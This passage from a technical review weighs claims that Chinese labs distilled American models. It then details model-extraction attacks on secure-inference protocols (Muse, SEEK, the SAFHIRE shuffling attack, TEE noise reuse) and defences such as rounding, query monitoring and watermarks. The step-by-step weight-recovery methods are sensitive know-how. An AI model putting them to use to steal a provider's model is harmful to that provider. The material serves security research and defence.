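The three agencies may know more than the companies do, but they publish little of their evidence, and some of what they publish is inconsistent. They write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025, after that period had ended and more than half a year after R1 became public. DeepSeek could have used these models for later versions of V3, but the dates in the advisory cannot all be right. The models listed for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for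 anyone to download and use.

The accusers also have a stake in the outcome. Chinese companies offer open models that compete with theirs at much lower prices. Anthropic argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, since companies need chips to distil at scale. It adds that people unaware of the campaigns wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the restrictions have failed. OpenAI has called on Congress for legislation and tighter export controls, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report. This doesn't make the accusations false, but the companies benefit if lawmakers believe that the copying is extensive and effective.

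### Moonshot's response

The dispute became sharpest over Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot released in mid-July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop it, and the September advisory repeats the claim. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for the accusation and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

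Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy. 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, reports that he credited the model's gains to its original design and named a new training method that he said halves the cost of reaching the same performance. His denial addresses the claim that K3 is a copy but does not settle whether Moonshot's training data included some of Claude's answers.

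Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied to Kratsios that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. He joked that training a leading model in 15 days would be a world record, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. This is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot built the whole model from Fable's answers. It is weaker if Moonshot had access to Fable before 1 July, or if it used the answers only to refine K3 after most of the training was done.

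In the campaign that OpenAI described, the 16,000 prompts of 24 and 25 July were sent at least a week after K3's release, so the answers could only have helped to train a later model.

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "entirely unfounded" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that by September China was threatening countermeasures if the United States constrained Chinese AI models. China's government also has an interest in the matter, since US officials had threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions.

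The finished model might provide evidence that does not depend on either side. Thairath Online reports that outside researchers tested K3 on 90 questions and found its results notably similar to another model's. Similar answers are weak evidence of a copying campaign, because text written by Claude and ChatGPT is all over the web and can enter any company's training data. The fingerprint that Finlayson and colleagues describe would not help either, because it identifies a model by its last layer, and a model trained on another model's answers has its own last layer.

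### How much the answers are worth

Even if all the accusations are accurate, the number of exchanges does not show how much a competitor gained from them. Nathan Lambert, who helped to build the open Olmo 3 models, examined Anthropic's February figures in his newsletter, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to make a noticeable difference to a large model, and suspects that a small team was responsible for them. Moonshot and MiniMax together collected far more, between 150 and 400 billion tokens if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000. The Olmo 3 team used 20 billion tokens for the comparable stage of its training, in which a model learns from example answers. Ten times as much would be reasonable for a larger project, so Lambert thinks this data could have improved the companies' models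 meaningfully.

The advisory is little help in checking his estimate, because its "billions of tokens" could mean five billion (a modest dataset) or several hundred billion.

Lambert still does not regard distillation as a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' success, for two reasons. First, the gains are uneven. A company can improve quickly at a task where it lacks its own training data, but training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse, and researchers often cannot predict when this will happen. Second, much of the effort of training a leading model now goes into reinforcement learning, in which the model has to learn from its own attempts, and a company needs its own chips to generate them.

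The experiments by Javaheri and colleagues partly support him. Reinforcement learning usually improved their student models more than distillation did, although combining the two worked best. A stronger model can also help with reinforcement learning by writing the tasks or grading the attempts, and Anthropic says the Chinese laboratories used Claude for both. Lambert doubts that DeepSeek used the grades while its model was training, because DeepSeek spread its requests across so many accounts.

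A commentator quoted by SiliconANGLE makes a similar argument. Anyone can run open models such as Kimi K3 or Z.AI's GLM and collect as many answers as they like. If distillation were enough, everyone could catch up with those models, and they have not. Dean Ball, who leads work on OpenAI's long-term strategy, also conceded that distillation cannot explain K3's performance, according to 李. Both points are evidence against the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, but distillation could still save a capable company months of work or a large amount of computing.

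Lambert thinks the main attraction of training on another model's output is that it saves computing power. A company that cannot buy enough chips can pay for another company's model to produce training data. He adds that Olmo's developers, like many organisations, used data generated by other models. His own work depends on this practice, so he has an interest in how lawmakers treat it.

SCSP, a think tank, compares the best American and Chinese models on an index of more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing came before the copying they describe, and the gap widened during it. SCSP warns that the scores do not distinguish the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation. The gap might have widened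 further without the copying, and nobody outside the companies has the training records needed to work out by how much.

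## Attacks on secure-inference protocols

Unlike the companies in the previous section, a provider that uses secure inference cannot read the prompts it receives. The security definition still allows clients to copy its model through ordinary queries, and researchers have done this on encrypted services. They have also found protocols that leak far more than an ordinary service, either because the client can cheat during the computation or because the designers did not hide the intermediate values well enough.

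### Copying a model through working encryption

*Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), which presents encryption tools for the statistics language R, includes a simple demonstration. A hospital sends a laboratory four encrypted biomarker values. The laboratory computes a weighted sum under encryption and returns an encrypted risk score, which only the hospital can decrypt. The hospital then repeats the earlier attack on a logistic regression, this time with encrypted queries. It sends one query with all four values set to 0 and four queries, each with a different value set to 1 and the rest at 0. From the five scores it calculates the laboratory's weights and bias to within 1.2 × 10⁻¹³, the precision of the encryption scheme.

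The laboratory could require several parties to cooperate in decrypting each score, but this does not stop the extraction if they approve every request.

*Model Stealing Attacks On FHE-based Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning through Adversarial Examples* (Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The network is an example application from the documentation of Concrete-ML, an open-source framework that converts trained models to run on encrypted inputs. The server runs the whole network on ciphertexts, and the client receives only an encrypted label. The network was trained on 50,000 images and classified 96% of test images correctly.

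The attackers knew the network's design and had 1,000 correctly labelled images, which a client might get from a provider to test the service. They made new images by adding a fixed amount to the pixel values, sent these to the service, and trained their own network on the newly labelled images and the original 1,000. The best copy was right 85% of the time after 3,000 queries when they changed every pixel, and 88% after 4,000 when they changed only the pixels that form the digit.

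The team describes this as 5,000 queries, a tenth of the size of the victim's training set, for a 7% loss in accuracy. But only 4,000 of the 5,000 training examples needed a query; the attackers already had the other 1,000 images.

The experiment clearly shows that the encryption did not stop the attack, but it is weaker evidence about the quality of the copy. The team reports no accuracy for a network trained only on the 1,000 labelled images, which might nearly match the copy on a task this easy. The team also tested the copy on the victim's training images and the victim on separate test images, so the two accuracies are not strictly comparable.

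Chaturvedi's team then added adversarial training, a well-known defence in which the developer also trains the model on altered images with their correct labels. The victim model's accuracy rose to 97%, but the copy's accuracy also rose, to 89% after 3,000 queries. In a variant, the developer labelled the altered images with the original model's answers, and the copy reached 90% after 8,000 queries. Adversarial training may have given the attackers better labels, because it teaches a model to classify altered images correctly. A provider that sees only ciphertexts also cannot detect that thousands of the images it classifies are nearly identical.

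### The client's part in a hybrid protocol

Because homomorphic encryption is slow, many systems, including Gazelle, are hybrids. They use encryption for the linear layers, which multiply by weights and add biases, and secret shares for everything else. Chen and Fan describe how such a protocol computes one layer:

1. The client sends the encrypted input of the layer.
2. The provider applies its weights and biases under encryption, subtracts a random number from each result and sends the ciphertexts back.
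3. The client decrypts them. It now holds each result minus a random number, and the provider holds the random number, so each of them has one share.
4. The two parties run a small protocol, often a garbled circuit, that applies ReLU to the sum of the shares and gives each party a share of the answer.
5. The client encrypts its new share and sends it. The provider adds its own share under encryption and starts the next layer.

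A client of an ordinary service chooses only its input, but in a secure-inference protocol it also handles a share of every intermediate value. A client that breaks the protocol's rules can change that share.

Suppose arithmetic again keeps only the last two digits, and the numbers from 50 to 99 stand for −50 to −1. The parties store a hidden value of −7 as 93, split into a client share of 30 and a provider share of 63. If both parties follow the protocol, ReLU turns −7 into 0.

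A cheating client adds 20 to its share before the ReLU step. The shares now sum to 50 + 63 = 113, which becomes 13, and ReLU leaves 13 unchanged. The parties receive new shares of 13, say 41 for the client and 72 for the provider. The client subtracts 20 from its share, leaving 21, and 21 + 72 = 93, or −7 again, so the original value has passed through ReLU unchanged.

The provider cannot detect this, because its shares are random numbers whatever the client does, and everything the client sends is encrypted or masked. The security proofs of these protocols assume a semi-honest client, so they do not rule out the trick.

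### Muse

In 2021 Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues turned this weakness into an extraction attack in *Muse*. Before each ReLU, the client adds a shift large enough to make every hidden value positive, then removes it afterwards. The whole network then behaves like a linear function. The attackers in the earlier experiments needed millions of queries largely because they had to work around ReLU, which this client can disable.

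The attack in *MUSE* needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best black-box attack, a 2020 method by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov that recovers a network one layer at a time. It also recovered the weights exactly instead of approximately. In the slides for their talk on *MUSE*, Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues add that the number of queries depends on the number of parameters and not on the network's depth. They tested the attack on networks with 60 times as many parameters as the black-box attack had handled. They list MiniONN, Gazelle, Delphi and CrypTFlow2 among the protocols with the vulnerable structure.

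If the service returns logits, each query gives one equation per category, so Chen and Fan estimate that extracting a model with *n* categories takes one query for every *n* parameters. A model with ten categories and 100,000 parameters would need about 10,000 queries. The black-box attack took about 3 million queries on a single-output network of that size.

In a hybrid protocol, hiding the values between layers therefore protects the weights only if the client is honest.

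### SEEK

Muse's attack needs logits, and small numerical errors build up as a network gets deeper. Chen and Fan designed SEEK to work on networks of any depth using only labels.

The client first finds a tie, a set of shifts at which two labels are equally likely. It can check for a tie by adding a tiny amount to each label's final score in turn and seeing whether the answer switches. The client then measures one hidden value at a time by looking for the change that breaks the tie.

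Suppose a hidden unit has weight 3 and bias −8, and feeds into a ReLU. The client wants both numbers.

1. It subtracts a large number from every value entering the ReLUs of the previous layer, so that they all return 0. The unit's value is then just its bias.
2. It adds 1 to the unit's value, then 2, and so on. ReLU still returns 0 and the tie holds until the total passes zero. The tie breaks just above 8, so the bias is −8.
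3. It adds 5 to one of the zeros entering the layer. The unit's value is now 3 × 5 − 8 = 7.
4. For a positive value, the client subtracts an amount before the ReLU and adds the same amount back afterwards. Nothing changes until the amount exceeds the value. The tie breaks just above 7.
5. The weight is (7 + 8) / 5 = 3.

Only the target value changes while the tie holds, so errors do not build up across layers. The client can also attack any layer without first recovering the others, so it can divide the work among many accounts.

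Chen and Fan tested SEEK on ResNet-18, a photograph classifier with 11.7 million parameters. SEEK used an average of 45.8 queries per parameter and recovered the weights with an average error of about 0.004%. Black-box attacks on networks that return only labels have achieved full recovery with just 16 neurons in each hidden layer.

SEEK also recovers the scale of each unit's weights, which ordinary queries cannot reveal. A client can measure this scale directly by adding an exact amount, such as 5, to a hidden value. The last layer is an exception, because labels depend only on differences between scores.

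Extracting all of ResNet-18 at 45.8 queries per parameter would still take about 536 million queries, or 17 years if the client sent them one after another and each prediction took one second. If the server returned logits, Muse's rate of one query per thousand parameters would give about 11,700 queries for this 1,000-category model, but Chen and Fan list ten layers as the greatest depth for that attack. Returning only labels therefore still slows a cheating client considerably.

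### Rounding away the noise in shuffled outputs

Some newer designs avoid the two-party ReLU protocol. In SAFHIRE, a hybrid system from 2025, the provider computes each linear layer under encryption. The client decrypts the result, applies ReLU itself and encrypts the output for the next layer. This saves time and communication, but the client sees the intermediate values and could work out the weights from them. The provider therefore shuffles each layer's results into a secret order before returning them. ReLU acts on each number separately, so the client can still apply it, and the provider restores the order before the next layer.

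Kim and Lee (2026) showed in *Shuffling is Not Enough* that SAFHIRE's shuffling does not hide the weights as its designers intended. The attack uses only valid inputs, which the protocol lets the client choose freely.

SAFHIRE relied partly on the small random errors that encryption adds to each result. The correct results are evenly spaced, like the whole numbers. If an error exceeds half the spacing, the client may round to the wrong value and the prediction may be wrong. A protocol that decrypts correctly must therefore keep its errors below half the spacing, and the client can remove errors that small by rounding.

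Suppose a layer has two inputs, three outputs and no biases, and its weights on the first input are 4, −1 and 2. The client sends (1, 0) and sees the outputs shuffled and with noise added, as 2.3, 3.8 and −1.4. It rounds these to 2, 4 and −1. It now knows all the weights on the first input, but not which output each belongs to. It then sends (0, 1) to get the weights on the second input.

A layer with *d* inputs takes *d* queries like these, plus one all-zero query to get the biases. Kim and Lee proved that *d* + 1 queries are always enough to recover the sorted lists, and that no method can do so in fewer than *d* when there are no biases. If there are biases, each list contains sums of a weight and a bias, which the client generally cannot separate.

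In a test on ResNet-20, an image classifier with 21 linear layers and about 270,000 parameters, the attack recovered every list without error using 5,712 queries. The test ran on the encryption software that SAFHIRE is built on. Simulations on larger networks, including an image transformer with 86 million parameters, also gave no errors.

For each input of a layer, the client recovers the complete sorted list of weights, or of weights plus biases, but does not learn which output each number belongs to. For layers after the first, it also does not know which input each list belongs to, because the provider rearranges the inputs.

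This is enough to identify a model. Kim and Lee trained 20 copies of ResNet-20 from different random starting points and could tell every pair apart. They also matched all 15 fine-tuned models they tested to the models their developers had started from. A client could use this to find out whether two services run the same model, or whether a product uses a modified version of a known model.

The leaked lists are less useful for copying the model. With 5,000 queries, a student model trained on the victim model's logits classified 71.6% of test images correctly, and adding statistics from the lists raised this to 74.7%. But statistics from an unrelated network of the same design raised it to 74.0%, so little of the gain came from the leaked information.

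Kim and Lee's theorem covers providers that choose a new shuffle for every query, for which sorted lists are the natural thing to recover. SAFHIRE, as they describe it, keeps one order for a whole session. A client could therefore line up the session's rounded answers, subtract the answer to the all-zero query and obtain the layer's weights, except for the order of its inputs and outputs. That would be a much more serious leak than the one they measured, because the order does not matter to a thief.

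SAFHIRE's designers also argued that noise and shuffling together provide differential privacy. Kim and Lee object that this guarantee compares two inputs to the same model, whereas a model thief wants to distinguish two models given the same input. They add that the noise is too small to provide even that guarantee. For example, if two inputs lead to results of 3 and 4 and the error is always below a half, the noisy results never overlap, so an observer can always tell them apart.

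A provider could add more noise. With noise at 100 times the limit for correct decryption, ResNet-20 kept its accuracy of 82%, but Kim and Lee could still identify all 20 models. At 1,000 times the limit, they could identify only one, but accuracy fell to 59%. A client can also repeat each query and average the answers. Five repetitions reduced the error of the recovered weights from 0.92 to 0.38.

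### Reused noise in partly shielded hardware

Shuffling also protects weights in some designs that use trusted execution environments, where a company installs its model on the customer's machine. The protected environment is often too small or too slow to run a large language model, so the shuffled weights stay on an ordinary graphics processor and the environment stores the secret order. The cloud services described earlier instead run the whole model inside protected hardware.

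Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, studied the TransLinkGuard design. Once in each layer, the trusted execution environment (TEE) has to reorder a list of intermediate values without revealing the order. It adds random noise to the list, shuffles it and sends it to the GPU, which multiplies it by the shuffled weights. The TEE then subtracts the effect of the noise from the result.

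Calculating the effect of fresh noise requires the same large multiplication that the design is meant to move out of the environment. A practical shortcut is to prepare a few noise lists, say ten, along with their effects, and combine them in random proportions for each query. The noise then differs each time, but it is always a mixture of the same ten lists.

In a small example of how an attacker can use this, there is a single prepared list, (1, 2, 1), and the environment multiplies it by a new random number for each query.

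1. The attacker sends (0, 0, 0) and sees (3, 6, 3), which is pure noise. All the noise must be a multiple of (1, 2, 1).
2. The attacker sends (1, 0, 0) and sees (5, 10, 6).
3. Subtracting 5 × (1, 2, 1) leaves (0, 0, 1), so the environment moves the first value to the third position.

The attacker repeats the last two steps for each remaining position. With ten prepared lists, they need ten samples of pure noise and then one query per position. Once they have the secret orders for each layer, they can put the weights back in place.

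Recovering one of a layer's secret orders took 14,346 queries and 6.2 minutes for Llama 3 8B, and 53,258 queries and 101 minutes for a 405B version. The reconstructed 8B model scored 82.34% on GSM8K, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version, because it no longer needed the environment.

Saini and colleagues ran these attacks on their own simulation of the protocol, which reused noise. They argue that any practical version would have to do the same. On their test machine, the model took 187 seconds to produce its first word with fresh noise and 3.6 seconds with prepared noise. Overall, fresh noise was 37 to 55 times slower. Preparing more lists of noise adds little protection, because the attack time grows only in proportion to the number of lists.

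The attacker here has more power than a client of an online service, because they own the machine and can read and change everything that passes between the protected environment and the graphics processor. The same researchers used a similar method against Soter, a system that checks the graphics processor's work by mixing in questions with known answers. An attacker who can recognise those questions can answer them correctly and falsify the other answers.

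### Repairs and their cost

The usual fix for hybrid protocols is to stop the client from changing its shares. *Muse* does this by attaching a message authentication code, or tag, to each share. In a simplified version, a share of 30 has the tag 30 × *k* + *r*, where only the provider knows *k* and *r*. A client that changes the share to 50 needs a tag that is 20 × *k* higher, and with numbers of realistic size it has almost no chance of guessing *k*.

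The ReLU step needs the same protection. The client needs keys that match its inputs to evaluate a garbled circuit, and Muse releases those keys only if the client's share has a valid tag. The proof then covers a client that deviates arbitrarily from the protocol, but it still assumes a semi-honest provider.

Lehmkuhl and colleagues built Muse on Delphi, a hybrid protocol for semi-honest parties. Once the client has its input, a prediction with Muse takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as with the semi-honest equivalent and needs 1.4 times as much communication. Much more of the overhead is in the preparation beforehand, where Srinivasan and colleagues report 20 times as much communication. Muse was still 13 to 21 times faster than existing protocols that resisted malicious clients.

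Later systems have removed much of this overhead. Chandran, Gupta and colleagues (2022) built *SIMC*, which needs 23 to 29 times less communication than Muse and runs inference up to 11.4 times faster, mainly because of a better protocol for ReLU. They report that SIMC even outperformed the best semi-honest system at the time.

In February 2026 Fang, Zheng and Gu presented *CRISP*, which cut communication by up to a further 94% and waiting time by up to 43% compared with SIMC. The comparisons between these systems use benchmarks dating back to Muse, such as a small classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, so they give little indication of how much communication and time a large language model would need.

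Optimising a sound repair can also break it. Garbled circuits normally work for only one input, but some researchers have designed reusable ones. Fang and colleagues found that combining SIMC with reusable circuits can expose the values entering and leaving each ReLU. The client then knows a linear layer's inputs and outputs and can calculate its weights by linear regression. In their test on one layer of a seven-layer network, the mean squared error of the recovered weights was below 0.0001. SIMC without reusable circuits does not have this leak.

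Designers can also keep the client out of all intermediate steps. Chen and Fan suggest running the whole network under homomorphic encryption or in garbled circuits, and Kim and Lee add the option of dividing the work among servers that do not collude. Fully encrypted inference avoids the attacks on intermediate values but remains slow.

Checking the client does not prevent leaks on the provider's side. In *SONNI*, Sperling and Kulkarni consider a model owner who rents another company's servers to run the encrypted computation. A dishonest server can encrypt the model's weights and return them to the client in place of the prediction. The owner cannot detect this, because the result looks like any other ciphertext.

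The client can also expose its secret key by sharing a decrypted result. Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that anyone who sees both the encrypted and the decrypted output of a CKKS computation can calculate the key from the small errors the scheme leaves in its results. The provider already has the encrypted output, so a client that reports its exact score back could let the provider decrypt its inputs. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* recommends adding noise to decrypted results before sharing them, with settings chosen for the specific computation.

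Some new protocols still do not protect against cheating clients. *SecMoE* (January 2026), a protocol for mixture-of-experts models, requires privacy only against a semi-honest client. A provider that sells predictions to strangers has little reason to assume that its clients are semi-honest.

Even a complete repair leaves the client with black-box access, so the five-query attack on the laboratory's model would work just as well over Muse or CRISP. *Gecko* (2026), which encrypts only the task-specific part of a model, states this limit in its threat model, where the client's access to class probabilities is an intended disclosure. The repair still greatly reduces what a client can steal. A cheating client can measure ResNet-18's weights almost exactly, whereas a client limited to ordinary queries can only train an imitation.

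| Protocol | Assumption that fails or does not help | Attack | Queries | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted linear model with four inputs | The client follows the protocol (true, but no obstacle) | Solve for the weights | 5 | None in the protocol, only changes to the answers or to access |
| Digit classifier on Concrete-ML | The client follows the protocol (true, but no obstacle) | Train a copy on returned labels | 4,000, plus 1,000 labelled images | None in the protocol, only changes to the answers or to access |
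| Hybrid protocols such as Gazelle and Delphi, returning logits | The client does not change its shares | Switch off ReLU (Muse) | 22 to 312 times fewer than a black-box attack | Authenticated shares, as in Muse, SIMC and CRISP |
| Hybrid protocols returning only labels, tested on ResNet-18 | The client does not change its shares | Measure hidden values at a tie (SEEK) | About 46 per parameter | Authenticated shares, or encryption of the whole computation |
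| SAFHIRE, tested on ResNet-20 | Noise and shuffling hide the weights | Round and sort the answers | 5,712 for sorted lists of weights | Hide intermediate values from the client |
| Partly shielded hardware like TransLinkGuard, tested on Llama 3 8B dimensions | Mixtures of prepared noise are unpredictable | Filter out the noise and recover the secret order | 14,346 for one secret order in one layer | Fresh noise, 37 to 55 times slower, or shielding the whole model |

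## Defences that limit what outputs reveal, and whether they work on encrypted queries

Under a repaired protocol, the client learns only the outputs. A provider that wants to reveal less must change the outputs or limit how many each client gets. It can also try to prove theft afterwards. Researchers designed most of these defences for services that can read every query and answer, which a provider using secure inference cannot do.

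### Coarser answers

The simplest defence is to return fewer digits. The logistic regression that a client copied with three queries has weights 2 and −1, and it returned probabilities of 0.622, 0.924 and 0.378. If the service rounds these to 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, the client calculates weights of about 1.95 and −0.98. Rounding to one decimal gives weights of about 1.79 and −0.81, which is still a rough copy.

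A client who can send any number as input can also recover the digits lost to rounding. The rounded score changes from 0.62 to 0.63 where the true probability is 0.625, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.511. With *x*₂ at 0, the client searches for this change by repeatedly halving the interval between *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₁ = 0.01, and finds it near *x*₁ = 0.0054. Twenty queries shrink the interval a millionfold. Three such points, not all at the same threshold, determine all three parameters almost exactly. Rounding therefore increases the number of queries the attack needs from 3 to about 60.

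Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding confidence scores to four or five decimals did not hinder their attacks. Rounding to two or three decimals made the copied models worse, but they were still much better than copies made from labels alone.

If the service returns only the label, an attacker needs even more queries, about 50 times as many for the linear models in the same study. This also makes the service less useful to honest customers, since a doctor can no longer distinguish a diagnosis made with 51% confidence from one made with 99%. Every attack on classifiers described so far now has a label-only version. In 2020 Christopher Choquette-Choo and colleagues developed one for membership inference. Their attack alters a record slightly in many ways and checks how often the label stays the same, because a model's labels tend to be more stable around its training examples. It worked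 about as well as attacks that use scores, though it needs many queries per record instead of one or two.

A provider can make an answer coarser without seeing it. A protocol that uses garbled circuits can pick the top label and reveal nothing else. Picking the top label takes more computation under homomorphic encryption, but the Concrete-ML digit classifier returned only an encrypted label, and attackers were still able to copy it.

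### Answers with deliberate errors

In 2019, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, who built Knockoff Nets, proposed a more aggressive defence called prediction poisoning. The service shifts its confidence scores, within a set limit, in the direction that would most mislead a network training on them. They reported that this raised the error rate of the attacker's copy by a factor of up to 85, with little effect on ordinary customers.

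Many defences of this type keep the top label unchanged so that customers still get the right answer. Chaturvedi and colleagues explain that the aim is to force the attacker to rely on the labels alone. This gives only modest protection, since attackers have trained good copies on labels. *D-DAE*, an attack from 2023, instead trains a network to estimate the original scores from the altered ones.

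Encryption rules out some of these methods. Chaturvedi and colleagues give the example of adding noise only to the low probabilities, which fails because a provider that holds ciphertexts cannot see which probabilities are low. Adding noise that does not depend on the values is much easier, because the provider can add random numbers to the encrypted scores.

Xue, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *RobPI*, built a system that does this. They designed it against a client who wants to fool a model, for example to make a face-recognition login accept a stranger as an administrator. Such a client changes an image a little, checks whether the score for the correct person fell, keeps the change if it did and tries another. Their own version of the attack needs a third to an eighth as many queries as the best earlier ones. Noise makes the client misjudge some of the changes. If a change moves the true score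 by *A* and the noise has standard deviation *σ*, the probability that the client sees a move in the wrong direction is

½ − ½ erf(|*A*| / 2*σ*)

where erf is the error function, a standard way of writing areas under the normal curve. With a true change of 0.01 and noise of 0.02, the client is wrong 36% of the time. RobPI cut the attack's success rate by about 92% and raised the number of queries needed more than tenfold.

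A client can counter the noise by repeating each query. Averaging 100 answers reduces the noise from 0.02 to 0.002, and the client is then wrong about 2 times in 10,000. Xue and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for zero-mean noise and recommend adding noise with a nonzero mean to the last two layers. A constant shift in the last layer would cancel when the client compares two answers, so any protection has to come from the layer before it.

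The RobPI paper reports no tests against model extraction, and the defence is probably less effective there, because a student network trained on thousands of noisy scores averages out much of the noise. Adding more noise would hinder the student network, but it would also change the top label for honest customers when two categories have similar scores.

Jin and colleagues add different random noise to many copies of the input, run the model on each copy and return the most common label, so small changes to the input rarely change the answer. They prove that if, with confidence 1 − *α*, the label is constant within some distance of an input, then an observer of the label gains an advantage of at most *α*/2 in telling that input from any other within that distance.

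This removes the signal that label-only inversion needs, because the attack works by finding where the label changes. The attack's success rate on the face classifier fell from 73% to 4%. At a milder setting, the classifier was right 98.4% of the time and the attack succeeded 21% of the time. In a separate test, the range of hidden-attribute values consistent with the model's answer widened from a median of 23.5 to 30.0, so an observer could still narrow down a person's attribute, but less precisely.

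Jin and colleagues also found in tests that their defence does not stop distillation. A thief wants the general pattern of labels, which smoothing has to preserve to keep the service useful. The method does not require the provider to read the input, but running 100 noisy copies would increase Gazelle's time per prediction from 30 milliseconds to three seconds.

### Monitoring queries

PRADA, which Mika Juuti and colleagues published in 2018, detects machine-made queries by their regularity. For each new query, it measures the distance to the nearest earlier query with the same label. Among customers' own photographs, these distances roughly follow a normal distribution. An attacker who makes images by adding a fixed amount to old ones produces many nearly equal distances, and PRADA raises an alarm when the distribution departs too far from normal. In the team's tests, it caught every extraction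 attack known at the time without a false alarm.

An attacker can avoid that pattern by sending ordinary photographs, as Knockoff Nets does, or by mixing in irrelevant queries. They can also divide the queries among several accounts. SEAT, a 2021 detector by Zhanyuan Zhang, Yizheng Chen and David Wagner, trains a network to recognise similar queries and cancels accounts that send too many of them. It raised the cost of extraction by 3.8 to 16 times against attackers who knew about it and adapted. This is a useful delay, but a company stealing a valuable model could afford the extra cost.

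Secure inference disables these monitors. Chaturvedi and colleagues considered several designs. One stores queries and flags new ones that are too close to earlier ones, another compares the activity of the hidden layers with that of normal inputs, and another runs two models and checks whether they agree. The provider could compute all of these checks under encryption, but only the suspected client could decrypt the results.

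That objection is not quite complete, because a provider can act on a result it cannot read. Suppose the encrypted computation produces a flag *f*, which is 1 for a suspicious query and 0 otherwise. The provider can return (1 − *f*) times the answer, so the client receives zero for a suspicious query. However, comparing each query with thousands of earlier ones would add much more computation to an already slow method. Under ordinary homomorphic encryption, the provider could also only compare queries encrypted with the same key, so a client could avoid detection by using several accounts with different keys. The zeros would also show the attacker which queries to avoid.

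Trusted execution environments still allow query monitoring, because the code inside them works on unencrypted data. A provider can include a monitor in the attested code and receive only its verdict. Clients can inspect that code to confirm that it reports nothing else, but this also lets dishonest clients study the monitor's rules.

### A proof that monitoring cannot always work

A provider cannot rely on monitoring to protect every kind of model from extraction, even if it reads every query. Ari Karchmer proved this in 2022, under a standard cryptographic assumption, in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*.

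His theorem concerns defences that look only at a client's queries and decide whether to keep answering. He calls such a defence complete if it lets through honest clients, whose queries come from an expected distribution, and sound if it stops anyone who would otherwise reconstruct the model. He proved that, if the assumption holds, no efficient defence can be both complete and sound for models that a decision tree of moderate size can compute.

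Monitoring is meant to force an attacker to query the model as an honest client would. A monitor that rejected every unusual list of queries would make decision trees harder to steal, because an attacker who chooses the queries can learn them efficiently, but nobody knows an efficient way to learn them from random examples.

Karchmer's attack gets around this with covert learning, which he and Ran Canetti had introduced a year earlier. The attacker chooses queries that carry the information they need but disguises them so the list looks random. The disguise uses a problem called learning parity with noise. If the secret bits are 1, 0, 1 and the random bits are 1, 1, 0, the secret selects the first and third random bits, 1 and 0. Their sum is odd, so the result is 1. Anyone who sees enough rows of random bits and their results can solve for the secret. If a small share of the results are flipped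 at random, no efficient method for finding the secret is known, and the results look like coin tosses to anyone without it. The attacker chose the secret and can use it to interpret the model's answers.

The theorem assumes that this problem stays hard even for subexponential-time algorithms, which is stronger than the usual assumption. It also uses a simple model of honest traffic as random strings of bits. Karchmer extended the attack to other distributions in which each feature varies independently, but only for models that depend on a few features. Photographs and text are much more structured, so the theorem does not settle whether a monitor could protect an image classifier.

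The result also does not rule out defences that change the answers or limit their number. Encryption does not weaken the result, since a monitor that sees only ciphertexts has less information than the one in the proof.

### Watermarks

A watermark helps a developer detect a copied model but does not prevent copying. The developer trains the model to give strange answers to a few secret inputs, and later checks whether a suspected copy gives them too. Suppose a classifier with ten categories has 20 such inputs, each with a wrong label chosen at random. An independently built model would match each label about one time in ten, so its chance of matching at least 10 of the 20 is about 7 in a million.

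An ordinary watermark often disappears when a thief trains a copy on the model's answers, because the thief never sends the secret inputs that trigger it. Hengrui Jia and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with entangled watermarks, which make the network process the secret inputs with the same internal features as normal inputs. They could then claim ownership of a copy with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries to it. The watermark reduced the original model's accuracy by 0.81 percentage points on average.

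DAWN, by Sebastian Szyller and colleagues (2019), puts a watermark in the service's answers. The service returns a wrong label for fewer than 0.5% of each client's queries and records which ones. A copy trained on those answers learns the same mistakes, which also identify the account used to make it. Honest customers occasionally receive wrong answers too.

Text can carry similar marks. Tom Sander and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on watermarked text leaves a detectable trace in a language model even if only 5% of the training text is watermarked. If the American companies had marked their models' text, testing for this trace could have provided the independent evidence missing from the dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3.

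Watermarks can fail when the thief tries to remove them. Nils Lukas and colleagues tested published schemes for image classifiers in 2021 and concluded that none was robust in practice. Proof of theft is also of little use unless a court or regulator is willing to act on it.

A watermark trained into the model still works under secure inference, since the encrypted service runs the same weights. DAWN does not work as designed, because the provider would have to record queries it cannot read. An owner who suspects that a rival's encrypted service runs a stolen model can still check for the watermark by buying access and sending its secret inputs, and the rival cannot see that it is being tested.

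### Differential privacy

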